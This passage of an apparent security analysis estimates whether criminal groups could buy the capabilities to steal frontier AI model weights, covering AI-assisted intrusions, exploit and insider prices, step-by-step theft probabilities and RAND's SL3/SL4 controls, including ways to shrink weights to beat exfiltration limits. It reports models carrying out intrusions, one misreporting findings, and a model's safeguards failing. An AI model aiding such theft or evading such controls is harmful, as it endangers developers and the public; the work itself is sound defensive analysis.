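If the same gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an open model would match it between January and April 2027. The NCSC expects open models with comparable hacking ability during 2027. But AISI warns that it can't predict from its estimate whether open models will repeat the recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, let alone Astra's.

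Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives some reason to expect a longer delay. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. According to The Decoder, the test uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 but far below the leading American models, which averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

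OpenAI says Astra scores 100 per cent on ExploitBench. An open model with that ability could write exploits for recently patched flaws, so a gang would have less reason to buy them from a broker. But ExploitBench starts from known flaws, so it does not test whether a model can find zero-days.

Cost is unlikely to stop an OC3 group. At the prices AISI used, a long run in The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. These prices are for using each model through its developer. A group that wanted complete privacy would have to rent or buy suitable machines, but could do so with a small part of a $1 million budget.

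### Criminal AI services

Rapid7 found that most criminal AI products are commercial or open-weight models with a new interface, sometimes with added instructions meant to weaken the model's safeguards. WormGPT, the best-known brand, closed in August 2023, but other sellers still use the name for unrelated products. Basic subscriptions start at a few dozen dollars and the most elaborate systems can cost thousands, though some products are scams.

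An experienced gang gains little from such a service, since it can set up an open-weight model itself. A terrorist organisation with no technicians might gain more, but it would be less able to recognise a fake. According to Rapid7, buyers mainly want help with everyday criminal work such as writing phishing messages, forging documents and sorting stolen data. These uses make an OC3 gang more efficient without giving it state-grade capability.

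In June 2026, Rapid7 saw little sign that criminals were adopting fully autonomous hacking systems. A free tool called ARTEX changed this within months.

### Intrusions by criminals

Anthropic documented an early case in August 2025, in which a criminal used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and threatened to publish it. The model helped with the break-ins, wrote the threats, and analysed the victims' finances to set ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. One person with an AI model therefore did work that ransomware gangs usually divide among several specialists. The victims were not known to be especially well defended, and Anthropic eventually detected the activity and banned the accounts.

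ARTEX, a penetration-testing framework that appeared in the summer of 2026, uses an outside AI model to run several stages of an attack. Its creator said he had built it for authorised security tests and removed it from public view in October, but copies still circulate. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports on an alert of 13 November in which the FBI found that attackers mostly used cheap Chinese models, particularly from DeepSeek. Criminals and others are therefore already attacking companies with models well below the frontier.

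*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that both criminals and states use ARTEX, and that some intrusions gained privileged access in under three hours. Intruders took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, in attacks the FBI considers financially motivated. The FBI also says the tool lets people with little expertise run complex operations against several targets at once.

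Reports differ on the damage in another ARTEX case, which involved customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service. Infosecurity Magazine says the attackers gained access to the systems of more than 2,250 organisations. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* says that figure counts the organisations whose systems they tried to log in to, not those they breached. The second account is safer to rely on, because automated tools can easily make thousands of attempts.

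ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. It can also break into a weaker supplier and move from there into a more valuable company, which makes a developer's suppliers an even more likely way in. But the tool produces a lot of suspicious traffic, so an attack on a closely monitored company would probably depend on speed rather than stealth. The reported cases involve exposed credentials and neglected systems, and they don't show criminals using zero-days found by a model.

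### State-linked intrusions

In November 2025 Anthropic described a more ambitious operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that humans made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

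The model's reports sometimes included logins that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. An experienced state team can check for such errors, but a terrorist organisation that relies on a model because it has no hackers might miss them, which could waste its money or alert the victim. GTG-1002 also had its own operators and targets chosen by the state, so the case doesn't show what an OC3 gang would have achieved with the same model.

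Some recent cases don't fit either category. The Jakarta Post reports AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but doesn't say who carried them out. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The ARTEX cases suggest that much of that increase is real, though part of it may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

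### Estimates of the help AI gives

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to turn test scores into estimates of harm. They modeled nine kinds of attack, including ransomware attacks by an OC3 group. For each kind, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does if it succeeds. They estimated these first without AI, then with AI at different levels of ability.

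In seven of the nine cases, the best AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. The increase was even larger when the researchers assumed an AI that could solve every task in their two benchmarks. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. It helped most with getting into a system, running hostile code there and causing the final damage.

Nine security experts made the estimates for one kind of attack. For the others, the researchers used language models in the role of experts. The models' estimates were often more cautious than the humans' about how much AI would increase the number of attacks or the damage. The human experts disagreed much more about these quantities than about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, so an assessor should not take a multiplier for OC3 attackers from the paper.

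Expected damage is also a poor measure of the chance that someone steals a particular developer's weights. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises each of the four factors by 20 per cent. Expected damage then roughly doubles, but an attack that used to succeed 10 per cent of the time succeeds only 12 per cent of the time. A developer should care more about the change in success rate, along with any increase in the number of groups willing to attack it. The NCSC likewise expects AI to affect attackers' speed, scale and efficiency more than their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

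### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. It also reports that sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the model's abilities, since GPT-5.5 performed about as well on several tests. If Mythos Preview was not unique, defenders have more than one strong model to use.

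A leading AI developer is better placed than most companies because it can test its own network with its newest model, safeguards turned off, before releasing that model. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, the developer has at least that long to find and fix flaws that a gang might later find using one. This advantage is smaller against a gang that has bypassed the safeguards on a current commercial model.

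Governments are trying to help organisations deal with faster AI-driven attacks. *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026) describes an FBI campaign to help companies do this. In Britain, the NCSC now tells organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, and to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

Finding more flaws can increase the risk to an organisation that is slow to install updates, because a model that is good at writing exploits can quickly use each new fix to write an attack on systems that still lack it.

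## Estimating whether bought parts add up to stolen weights

A purchase usually helps with only one or two steps of a theft, and the theft fails if any step fails. An assessor can judge a set of purchases by estimating the chance that each step succeeds and multiplying those chances. In the invented example below, buying network access and recruiting an insider raise the chance that one attempt succeeds from about 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. Repeated attempts could make eventual success much more likely, unless the developer makes the weights very hard to copy out or reacts well to the first failure.

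### The procedure

1. List the steps a thief would have to complete against this particular developer.
2. Mark which steps each purchase would help with.
3. Estimate the chance of each step, assuming the thief has completed all the earlier ones.
4. Multiply these chances to get the chance that one attempt succeeds.
5. Work out what repeated attempts would add.

For most developers, the steps and purchases would look something like this:

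| Step | Purchases that help | What the buyer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Network access, an exploit, a hired phisher | Use the access before the developer closes it |
| Moving through the network | Exploits for internal software, ransomware affiliates, AI models | Find the systems that hold the weights without setting off alarms |
| Getting read access | An insider, stolen logins | Get past any second person who must approve access |
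| Exfiltration | Affiliates used to copying large files, an insider who knows the monitoring | Move terabytes out before anyone stops the transfer |
| Running the model | Rented machines, a technician | Set the model up and keep it running |

Each estimate has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. For example, a 20 per cent chance of read access applies to an intruder who is already close to the weights. If the assessor instead estimates an outsider's chance of getting read access, and then multiplies it by the chance of getting in, they count the same obstacle twice and the result is too low.

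Murray and colleagues build their estimates of AI-assisted attacks in much the same way, and also cover steps that an attacker can complete by several techniques. Suppose a thief could get in by phishing (30 per cent), with an exploit (20 per cent) or through a supplier's login (40 per cent). If the attempts are independent, a thief who can try all three has a 66 per cent chance that at least one works, compared with at most 40 per cent for a thief who can try only one. If the thief must stay unnoticed, the chance is probably closer to 40 per cent, because each failure could raise an alarm.

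Two of their simplifications help avoid counting the same difficulty twice. They use one probability for each kind of action, however often the attack needs it, because a method that has worked on one machine is more likely to work on the next, so an assessor should not multiply by 0.3 again for every server the thief must cross. In some models, they also leave out a separate step for evading detection because their other estimates already account for it.

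### An illustrative theft

Suppose a capable gang has a 50 per cent chance of getting into a developer's network, a 30 per cent chance of then reaching the systems around the weights, a 20 per cent chance of getting read access and a 30 per cent chance of copying the weights out. The chance of theft is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.9 per cent. The table shows how purchases and a better defence would change that figure. All the step chances are invented.

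| Attempt | Getting in | Movement | Read access | Exfiltration | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purchases | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9% |
| Bought access | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.6% |
| Bought access and an insider | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.9% |
| The same purchases against tight exfiltration limits | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.5% |

Buying access nearly doubles the gang's chance of stealing the weights. No purchase that only helped with getting in could more than double it, because the gang already had a 50 per cent chance at that step. The insider triples the chance. A purchase helps most at the step where the thief is least likely to succeed, so a cheap bribe can raise the overall chance more than an expensive exploit.

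The figure of 0.9 for bought access is generous because it assumes that the seller really has a way into the developer's network. If half the offers were fake, and a cheated gang fell back on its original 0.5 chance of getting in, the average chance of getting in would be 0.7 and the chance of theft would be 1.3 per cent. If the seller has access only to a supplier, the assessor must add a step for crossing from the supplier to the developer. With a 30 per cent chance of crossing, the 4.9 per cent in the table falls to 1.5 per cent.

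Small errors in the inputs also multiply. If the true chance of every step were half the estimate, the overall chance would fall from 4.9 to 0.3 per cent. If each were double the estimate, capped at 1, it would rise to 36 per cent. The procedure is therefore much better for comparing purchases and defences than for estimating how likely a theft is. An assessor should report a range and identify the step that causes most of the uncertainty.

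### Repeated attempts

If ten independent attempts each had a 4.86 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.0486)¹⁰, or about 39 per cent. Cutting the chance of exfiltration in each attempt from 0.3 to 0.03 would lower that to about 5 per cent. A defence that looks excessive for a single attempt can therefore be reasonable when attackers can try repeatedly.

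Real attempts affect each other. When a developer notices one, it can block the route the thief used, dismiss the insider and watch more closely. If each failure had a 50 per cent chance of leading to changes that end the whole campaign, the chance of success over ten planned attempts would be about 9 per cent instead of 39. But a failure that nobody notices can help the thief, who learns more about the network and may do better next time.

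Attempts can also fail for the same reason. An assessor might not know whether the exfiltration limits work, and might think the thief's chance of getting past them is equally likely to be 0.03 or 0.57. The average is still 0.3, so the estimate for one attempt doesn't change. But the chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls from 39 to about 33 per cent, because if the limits work, they will stop nearly every attempt.

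A thief with an exploit for a product that five developers use can also attack all five at little extra cost before the product's maker releases a fix, so one flaw could lead to several thefts in the same week. Different gangs may buy from the same seller, so an assessor should not assume that attempts by separate gangs are independent.

### What three budgets would buy

Published prices, along with some guesses, allow a rough sketch of what a buyer could afford with $1 million, $10 million or $50 million. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (2022), by Smeets, a cyber conflict researcher at ETH Zurich, gives one of the few published figures for attack infrastructure. It says the Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on the infrastructure it used to target people involved in the 2016 US presidential election.

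| Purchase | $1 million | $10 million | $50 million | Basis for the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network access, $6,400 each | 20 for $128,000 | 40 for $256,000 | 40 for $256,000 | Average asking price on one forum |
| Server exploits, $200,000 each | 2 for $400,000 | 10 for $2 million | 30 for $6 million | Contest prize and criminal's asking price |
| Browser exploits, $3 million each | None | 1 for $3 million | 3 for $9 million | Most a broker offered to pay for one |
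| Phone spyware | None | None | $7 million | NSO Group's standard price for European governments |
| Insiders | $160,000 | $1 million | $6 million | Guess, except that the Tesla recruiter promised $1 million |
| Infrastructure | $95,000 | $500,000 | $2 million | Fancy Bear's spending, then guesses |
| Hackers | 10 for six months, $217,000 | 10 for a year, $3 million | 30 for two years, $18 million | Remaining money, then a guess of $300,000 a year each |
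| Left over | Nothing | $244,000 | $1.7 million | |

The buyer with $1 million could pay each hacker about $3,600 a month, roughly twice the average wage on Conti's payroll. That might attract ordinary ransomware affiliates, but probably not people who could earn a share of large ransoms elsewhere. The buyer would have no money left for computers to run the stolen model, and would have to sell the weights or find more money.

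Twenty purchases of supplier access may be little better than one, because a developer that blocks one supplier from its internal systems probably blocks the others in the same way. If each purchase instead had an independent 10 per cent chance of getting the attacker into the developer's network, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the twenty worked.

A buyer who can afford to bribe an insider may not find one. Suppose the $1 million buyer has a one-in-four chance of finding someone willing before anyone reports the approach. If the chance of getting read access is 0.6 with an insider and 0.2 without one, this buyer's overall chance is 0.3. If the chance of finding a willing insider were one in two for the $10 million buyer and three in four for the $50 million buyer, their overall chances would be 0.4 and 0.5. The next table combines these figures with guesses for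 the other steps.

| Budget | Getting in | Movement | Read access | Exfiltration | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.2% |
| $10 million | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8.4% |
| $50 million | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 17% |

Under these guesses, a buyer who spends fifty times as much is about five times as likely to succeed. No evidence supports the exact ratio, but there is good reason to expect diminishing returns. The buyer with $1 million already has close to the maximum chance of getting in, and no known seller offers a reliable way to copy terabytes out of a guarded network.

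A single developer would almost certainly notice some of fifty separate $1 million operations and change its defences. Treating the attempts as independent would therefore badly distort a comparison of these budgets, giving the fifty operations an 81 per cent chance of at least one success, against 17 per cent for one $50 million operation. Numerous cheap attempts could still be the greater danger if they were spread over many developers and several years.

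The budgets also make the common mistake of treating every price as an offer to sell. If no broker or spyware vendor would deal with the buyer, the buyer couldn't spend $16 million of the $50 million plan as intended. The buyer could spend it on more hackers or larger bribes, but that would be a different operation with a different chance of success.

### What money buys poorly

A buyer with $50 million has five times the budget in RAND's definition of OC4, but still lacks the other means it lists. The buyer also pays more per operation than a state does, because a state can reuse its capabilities, as RAND notes. If a state spent $5 million on a set of exploits and used it in 100 operations, the exploits would cost $50,000 per operation. A gang that wanted a similar set for one theft would have to pay the seller's full asking price, and more for exclusive use.

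A gang can buy only small pieces of a state's ability to intercept communications. The Sinaloa cartel's hacker obtained an official's call records, and the hack-for-hire group Void Balaur advertised such records. Smeets describes a much larger operation by the British agency GCHQ against Belgacom, a partly state-owned Belgian telephone company. In stages between 2010 and 2011, GCHQ got deep enough into the network to secretly intercept the communications of targets using their phones abroad. A thief could use ongoing interception like this to learn who runs an AI company's systems and how they work, whereas call records would show only whom an employee had spoken to.

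Legal protection is hard to buy because governments can withdraw it. Some Russian gangs get some protection without paying, by not attacking Russian targets. Yet in January 2022 Russia's FSB arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil after a request from the United States. A group that stole a model capable of helping with biological weapons would give even a tolerant government a reason to act against it. The people it tried to hire would know this and would probably ask for more money or refuse.

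Keeping the 81 people on Conti's payroll focused on one target for two years would have cost the gang about $3.5 million in wages, plus the ransoms they could have earned in that time. A state agency does not have to make a profit from each operation. However, one or two committed people could attempt a years-long operation on a modest budget. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils, a compression tool in many Linux systems, for more than two years before an engineer discovered a backdoor in it in March 2024. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

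A team that works well together takes time to build, however well it is paid. According to Krebs on Security, the ransomware group Conti employed 62 people in July 2021, mostly low-level coders and software testers, and its size varied wildly from month to month. Several times it had to fire many of its staff because of its own security breaches. In May 2021 one of its leaders wanted to hire 100 more coders. A new hire can write malware from the first week but is less useful in an operation where everyone has to know which alarms to avoid and when to stop.

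States also rehearse on cyber ranges, which Smeets describes as simulated networks where operators train and test their tools. Smeets quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who thinks it is harder to know what a tool will find in a target than to find an exploitable flaw. A gang can rent servers and build its own range, but it doesn't know what an AI developer's internal network looks like. An insider could describe the network, or careless employees could reveal details of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that staff give away sensitive information in casual conversations and conference talks.

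Every purchase also adds people who might cheat or inform on the buyer. To use invented numbers, if each outsider who knew about the plan had a 5 per cent chance of telling the police or the developer, a plan involving 20 outsiders would have a 36 per cent chance of staying secret, and one involving 60 would have about a 5 per cent chance. A buyer can reduce this risk by telling sellers nothing about the target, but a hacker who has to find and copy the weights will work out what is being stolen. A richer buyer can therefore pay for a larger operation but be less likely to finish it undetected.

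### RAND's eight vectors

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* rates eight attack vectors as likely feasible only for OC4 or OC5, so a gang would need a market to supply them. That should mean a score of 1 for OC1 to OC3 and a higher score for OC4 or OC5, but nine rows of RAND's scoring table fit this pattern. The count falls to eight only if we exclude military takeover, which scores above 1 for OC5 alone.

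The table gives RAND's scores for all nine, followed by a judgement about whether any documented market supplies them.

| Vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Could a gang buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors planted in the products or standards that control access | 1 | 2 | 2 | No known seller |
| Model extraction, rebuilding a model through the access its users have | 1 | 2 | 3 | No known service |
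| Side-channel attacks, such as reading secrets from a machine's emissions | 1 | 2 | 3 | Some equipment, but few specialists |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 | Partly, through burglars or bribed guards |
| Breaking physical hardware security | 1 | 2 | 3 | Perhaps, by deceiving a specialist laboratory |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 | Yes, but hardly in secret |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
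| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 3 | 5 | Partly, with stolen identities and hired accomplices |
| Leverage over the organisation as a whole | 1 | 3 | 5 | Not as a service, but gangs already extort companies |

A gang cannot order any of the nine as a finished product to use against an AI developer. Candidate placement, evading physical access controls and leverage over the organisation deserve the most attention. RAND gives OC4 attackers a score of 3 for each, and a gang could buy or supply some of what the three require. For example, a ransomware gang that had locked a developer's systems could demand a copy of the weights instead of money, although a developer that understood the danger would have strong reasons to refuse.

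An armed break-in shows why buying one component may not be enough to steal the weights. A drug cartel already has armed men, so it wouldn't need to hire any to attack a data centre. But they would still have to find the right machines, remove them or copy their contents, and decrypt the weights if the developer had encrypted them, all before the police arrived.

RAND gives a score of 1 to any chance of success up to 20 per cent, so repeated attempts might still succeed. The scores assume a target with only basic security, so an assessor should not use them in the multiplication for a well-defended AI developer. RAND's experts disagreed widely about physical attacks and human intelligence, which together account for six of the nine rows.

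Outside these nine rows, the markets matter most where a gang already has some chance and a state has a much better one. RAND scores OC3 attackers at 2 and OC4 attackers at 4 for two such vectors, eavesdropping and direct access to zero-days at scale. But it already scores OC3 attackers at 4 for finding and exploiting individual zero-days. A gang that buys a single zero-day therefore gains an ability RAND already expects it to have, while a gang that can keep buying them moves closer to OC4.

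A steady supply of zero-days looks affordable at published prices. Smeets cites an estimate by Jason Healey of Columbia University that the US government kept "probably dozens" of zero-days a year in 2015 and 2016. Thirty server exploits at $200,000 each would cost $6 million. But there is no public record of anyone selling a gang thirty working zero-days, and those for sale might not affect the software a particular developer uses. A government also has staff to test its exploits and replace them as software makers fix the flaws.

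### Tools and organisation

Scholars who study the spread of hacking capability would object that this account underestimates buyers. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities*, a 2019 report based on interviews with experts in universities, industry and government, describes how a buyer can "leapfrog" from an emerging threat to an established one. Its main example is the United Arab Emirates' hiring of former US intelligence staff, who may have worked at close to the level of the best national agencies and quickly improved the country's abilities. If a government with limited skills could hire an experienced team, a very rich private buyer might too.

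The report also includes a non-state case. In 2019 US prosecutors charged two Ukrainians, Artem Radchenko and Oleksandr Ieremenko, with hacking the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system to steal companies' unpublished results, which traders could profit from. If the charges are right, a small criminal group chose valuable information, stole it from a government agency and found a use for it. However, the files were far smaller than a leading model's weights, and the system was easier to reach than a developer's weights should be because it was built to receive documents from outside companies.

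Recent developments strengthen the argument about proliferation. In Lawfare's podcast interview *‘Ransom War’ with Max Smeets*, Smeets says that North Koreans have become initial-access brokers for Russian criminals. Ordinary gangs can therefore buy access from state hackers without finding a specialised exploit broker or pretending to be a government. In 2021, the Atlantic Council described the barrier to entry as a gradual rise rather than a cliff, and expected it to flatten over time. AI models that can take over simulated networks are likely to flatten it further.

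Smeets nevertheless argues that tools are a small part of what a military cyber force needs, and that people matter most. Besides hackers, he lists testers, system administrators, analysts who understand the target, strategists and lawyers. He also cites Rob Joyce, who then led the US National Security Agency's hacking unit. Joyce said that persistence and focus would get an attacker into any large network without zero-days, and he warned against imagining that states get in mainly by using them.

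Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, also argues that the skills of the organisations on both sides help determine whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, so a well-run developer can make an attack much harder. She also finds that attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical infrastructure rather than information networks, which is less reassuring here because weights are information.

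Only part of Smeets's case applies to thieves. A military command needs lawyers, staff to deal with other agencies and a plan for turning a successful intrusion into a political result. A gang needs none of these, and it may have to succeed only once. Even a poorly run criminal group can do a lot of damage. Conti was the world's largest ransomware group for several years, although Kirkus Reviews, discussing Smeets's later book on the group, calls the ecosystem it portrays "highly specialized if inefficient". Joyce's point also means that a patient gang might get into a developer's network without buying any exploits.

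The argument about proliferation is most convincing for the initial break-in, where there are many sellers and many victims whose cases show that the tools work. The later steps depend on understanding one particular network, so the argument about organisation is stronger there. RAND notes that its scores for separate attack vectors don't capture an attacker's ability to combine them in sequence. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* similarly says that buyers can leapfrog only if they also acquire the processes and people to go with their tools.

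The same purchase is therefore much more dangerous for some buyers to make than for others. In an invented example, an experienced ransomware gang has chances of 0.9 for getting in, 0.5 for movement, 0.2 for read access and 0.4 for exfiltration, or 3.6 per cent overall. Paying an insider who raises read access to 0.6 would bring this to about 11 per cent. A rich terrorist organisation with no technicians might have chances of 0.5, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.05 for the same steps, or 0.025 per cent overall. The same insider would also triple its chance, but only to 0.075 per cent. It would gain far more by paying the gang to carry out the whole theft.

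## Choosing protection against bought capability

A developer that wants to prevent misuse can stop at SL3, add selected SL4 controls, or adopt SL4 in full. Adding selected controls fits the evidence on hacking markets best, provided the developer completes SL3 first. Buyers can get past a developer's outer barriers more easily than they can buy a way to copy terabytes out unnoticed, so the most useful additions restrict access to the weights and the flow of outgoing data.

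| Choice | Main argument for it | Main cost | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 alone | Covers gangs, terrorists and insiders fairly quickly | Researchers lose direct access to weights | Anthropic's 2025 standard aims at mostly the same attackers |
| SL3 with selected SL4 controls | Protects the steps that money helps with least | Tighter limits on research and on serving customers | Anthropic has adopted some similar controls |
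| Full SL4 | Withstands a buyer who gets close to a state's means | Slower work, specialised data centres and a much larger security team | Anthropic recommends roughly this level across the industry for models that could help create novel weapons |

### What each choice costs

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks SL3 down into 262 controls against 31 attack vectors. RAND expects that a developer can phase in these controls within six to 12 months. In its 2024 study, RAND put the SL3 security team at two dozen people or 5 per cent of the company's staff, whichever is larger.

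SL3 affects researchers more than customers. Even authorised staff may use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, or on an isolated network. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals give full access to the weights, so researchers would have to adapt these tools or run them on the isolated network.

SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 people. At a hypothetical $300,000 each, they would cost $30 million a year, compared with $7.2 million for a team of 24. Disruption from meeting SL4's requirements could cost more than the salaries. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet its storage requirements and that popular machine-learning software would fail the required security reviews. The security team could also overrule product managers and executives, even on commercially important changes.

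A developer may have to delay a release to get its safeguards ready. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this in November to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. The delay shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up weeks of sales for security, although it did not concern weight theft.

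The benefit of full SL4 is harder to estimate than its cost. Some experts told RAND that the SL3 measures would be enough against every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. The most disputed SL4 measures were those that would slow work and collaboration the most.

A developer that adds selected SL4 controls risks installing an impressive data limit while leaving ordinary gaps open. RAND warns that strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another, and generally advises completing one level before spending on the next. But it says developers that must reach several levels within a few years can start early on measures that take a long time to build.

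### Controls that still work after a break-in

An attacker who has bought a way into the network still has to reach a person or program that can read the weights. For SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Programs that can access the weights should be few and simple. Even a function that returns one weight at a time is dangerous, because an intruder can keep running it until they have them all.

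Bribery is harder when fewer people can copy the weights. Suppose each of them has a 0.5 per cent chance of accepting a bribe in a given year. The chance that at least one accepts would be 92 per cent among 500 people, but under 10 per cent among 20. If every copy also needs a second person's approval, the gang needs two willing people among the 20, and the chance falls to about 0.4 per cent. The real chance would be higher if one corrupt employee could recruit another or use a colleague's unlocked computer.

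SL3 requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy of the weights. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect, so an intruder who has taken over two employees' computers can't put such a change into effect overnight.

SL3 also requires two independent security layers. RAND defines a layer as independent if its designers expect it to hold even when every other layer has failed completely. A firewall and a separate system that encrypts the weights might qualify, if an intruder who controls the firewall still can't get the keys. Two firewalls from the same manufacturer would not, because one zero-day could compromise both. SL4 requires four such layers because a state may have dozens of zero-days. A gang that can buy only one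 or two zero-days is much less likely to defeat even two layers.

Isolated storage reduces the number of ways to reach the weights. Under SL3, machines that hold weights are not used for less secure work or shared with other companies, so an attacker can't break in from another customer's virtual machine. SL4 puts the weights in a physically separate setup with a few tightly managed connections to the outside. This setup can be a single server or a whole data centre.

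Experts told RAND almost unanimously that confidential computing would be a major improvement. It uses the processor's hardware to protect data while a program is using it, so someone who controls the rest of the machine still can't read the weights. In 2024 it was not mature enough for large AI systems, and the versions for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. An assessor should check whether a developer's current hardware has closed these gaps.

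### Limits on outgoing data

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the developer lets no more than 10 gigabytes leave the protected systems each day. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 200 days to remove them. The limit gives the developer time to notice the theft, but only if someone is watching. If monitoring had a 2 per cent chance of catching the thief each day, the chance of catching them within 200 days would be 98 per cent. If nobody checked, the thief would eventually get a complete copy, and the model could still be dangerous even if newer ones had overtaken it.

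A thief might not need every byte. According to RAND, a model can work reasonably well with only four bits of each weight. If the developer stores 16 bits per weight, the thief could take 500 gigabytes instead of 2 terabytes, which would take 50 days. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each request, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Stealing the remaining 125 gigabytes would take 12.5 days, and the same monitoring would catch the theft only 22 per cent of the time. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the stored size.

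RAND suggests a much stricter limit for SL4 of about 5 per cent of the weights' size per year across all connections. For the 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or roughly 270 megabytes a day. Copying out the full model would take 20 years, and the 125-gigabyte version 15 months. Hardware enforces the limit, for example through cables that carry little data, so an intruder who controls the software can't switch it off. SL3 includes limits too, but they cover only some of the ways to use the weights.

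Answers to customers also count as outgoing data. If a million people each received 1,000 tokens a day, the answers would total about 4 gigabytes. That fits within a limit of 10 gigabytes a day but is about 15 times the SL4 limit. The developer could split the service among many isolated copies of the model, each with its own limit, but a thief who reached several copies could take a different part of the weights from each.

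The experts who spoke to RAND disagreed strongly about such limits. Some said the limits are extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others said they are ineffective and very harmful to it. Both views may be right for different systems. A developer could set a strict hardware limit wherever it stores weights or uses them for research, and a looser one on the machines that serve customers. It would let only text out of those machines and watch closely for unusual traffic.

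### Matching controls to purchases

| What the attacker buys | Control | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Second-hand exploit | Fast patching | SL3 gives staff devices two days to install critical updates and production systems seven |
| Zero-day | Independent layers | A single flaw doesn't expose the weights |
| Phone or laptop spyware | Dedicated devices | Staff reach sensitive systems only from locked-down work computers |
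| Access to a supplier | Supplier checks | No supplier can reach the weights, and any with other sensitive access must match the developer's security |
| Bribed employee | Insider programme | Regular screening, approval by a second person and an easy way to report offers |
| Hired hackers or an AI model | Monitoring and data limits | Staff can cut off an intruder before much data has left |

SL2 allows seven days to install security updates on staff devices and 21 days on production systems. SL3's shorter deadlines make second-hand exploits much less useful, but they date from 2024. For any system that can reach the weights, a developer should aim for the NCSC's newer target of installing updates within hours.

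The break-in at the password manager LastPass shows why work and personal devices should be separate. According to RAND, it began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after the software's maker had fixed the flaw. A company can't easily enforce updates on computers it doesn't manage. SL4 goes further by requiring devices with very few functions for sensitive work and banning phones near the weights.

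Supplier checks need to cover companies that have nothing to do with AI. Attackers got into the network of the American retailer Target through its heating and ventilation system and exposed the financial details of 110 million customers. RAND extends SL3's monitoring even to the air conditioners. A supplier can pass a review and be breached the following week, so a review is no substitute for cutting off its access to the weights.

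To guard against insiders, SL3 requires background checks for everyone and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. Colleagues may notice what formal checks miss. A US Defense Department study cited by RAND found that in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

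### Testing with a bought head start

In an ordinary security test, outside specialists, known as a red team, try to break in from the internet. They may spend most of their time on getting in, the step that a gang can most easily pay someone else to complete. To test what a purchase would achieve, the developer should give the red team the result of the purchase at the start:

- **A purchased foothold.** The team gets a working account at a supplier or an ordinary employee's login.
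- **A zero-day.** The team gets control of one fully updated machine, or the developer switches off one security layer in a safe copy of the system. This simulates an unknown flaw without anyone having to buy one.
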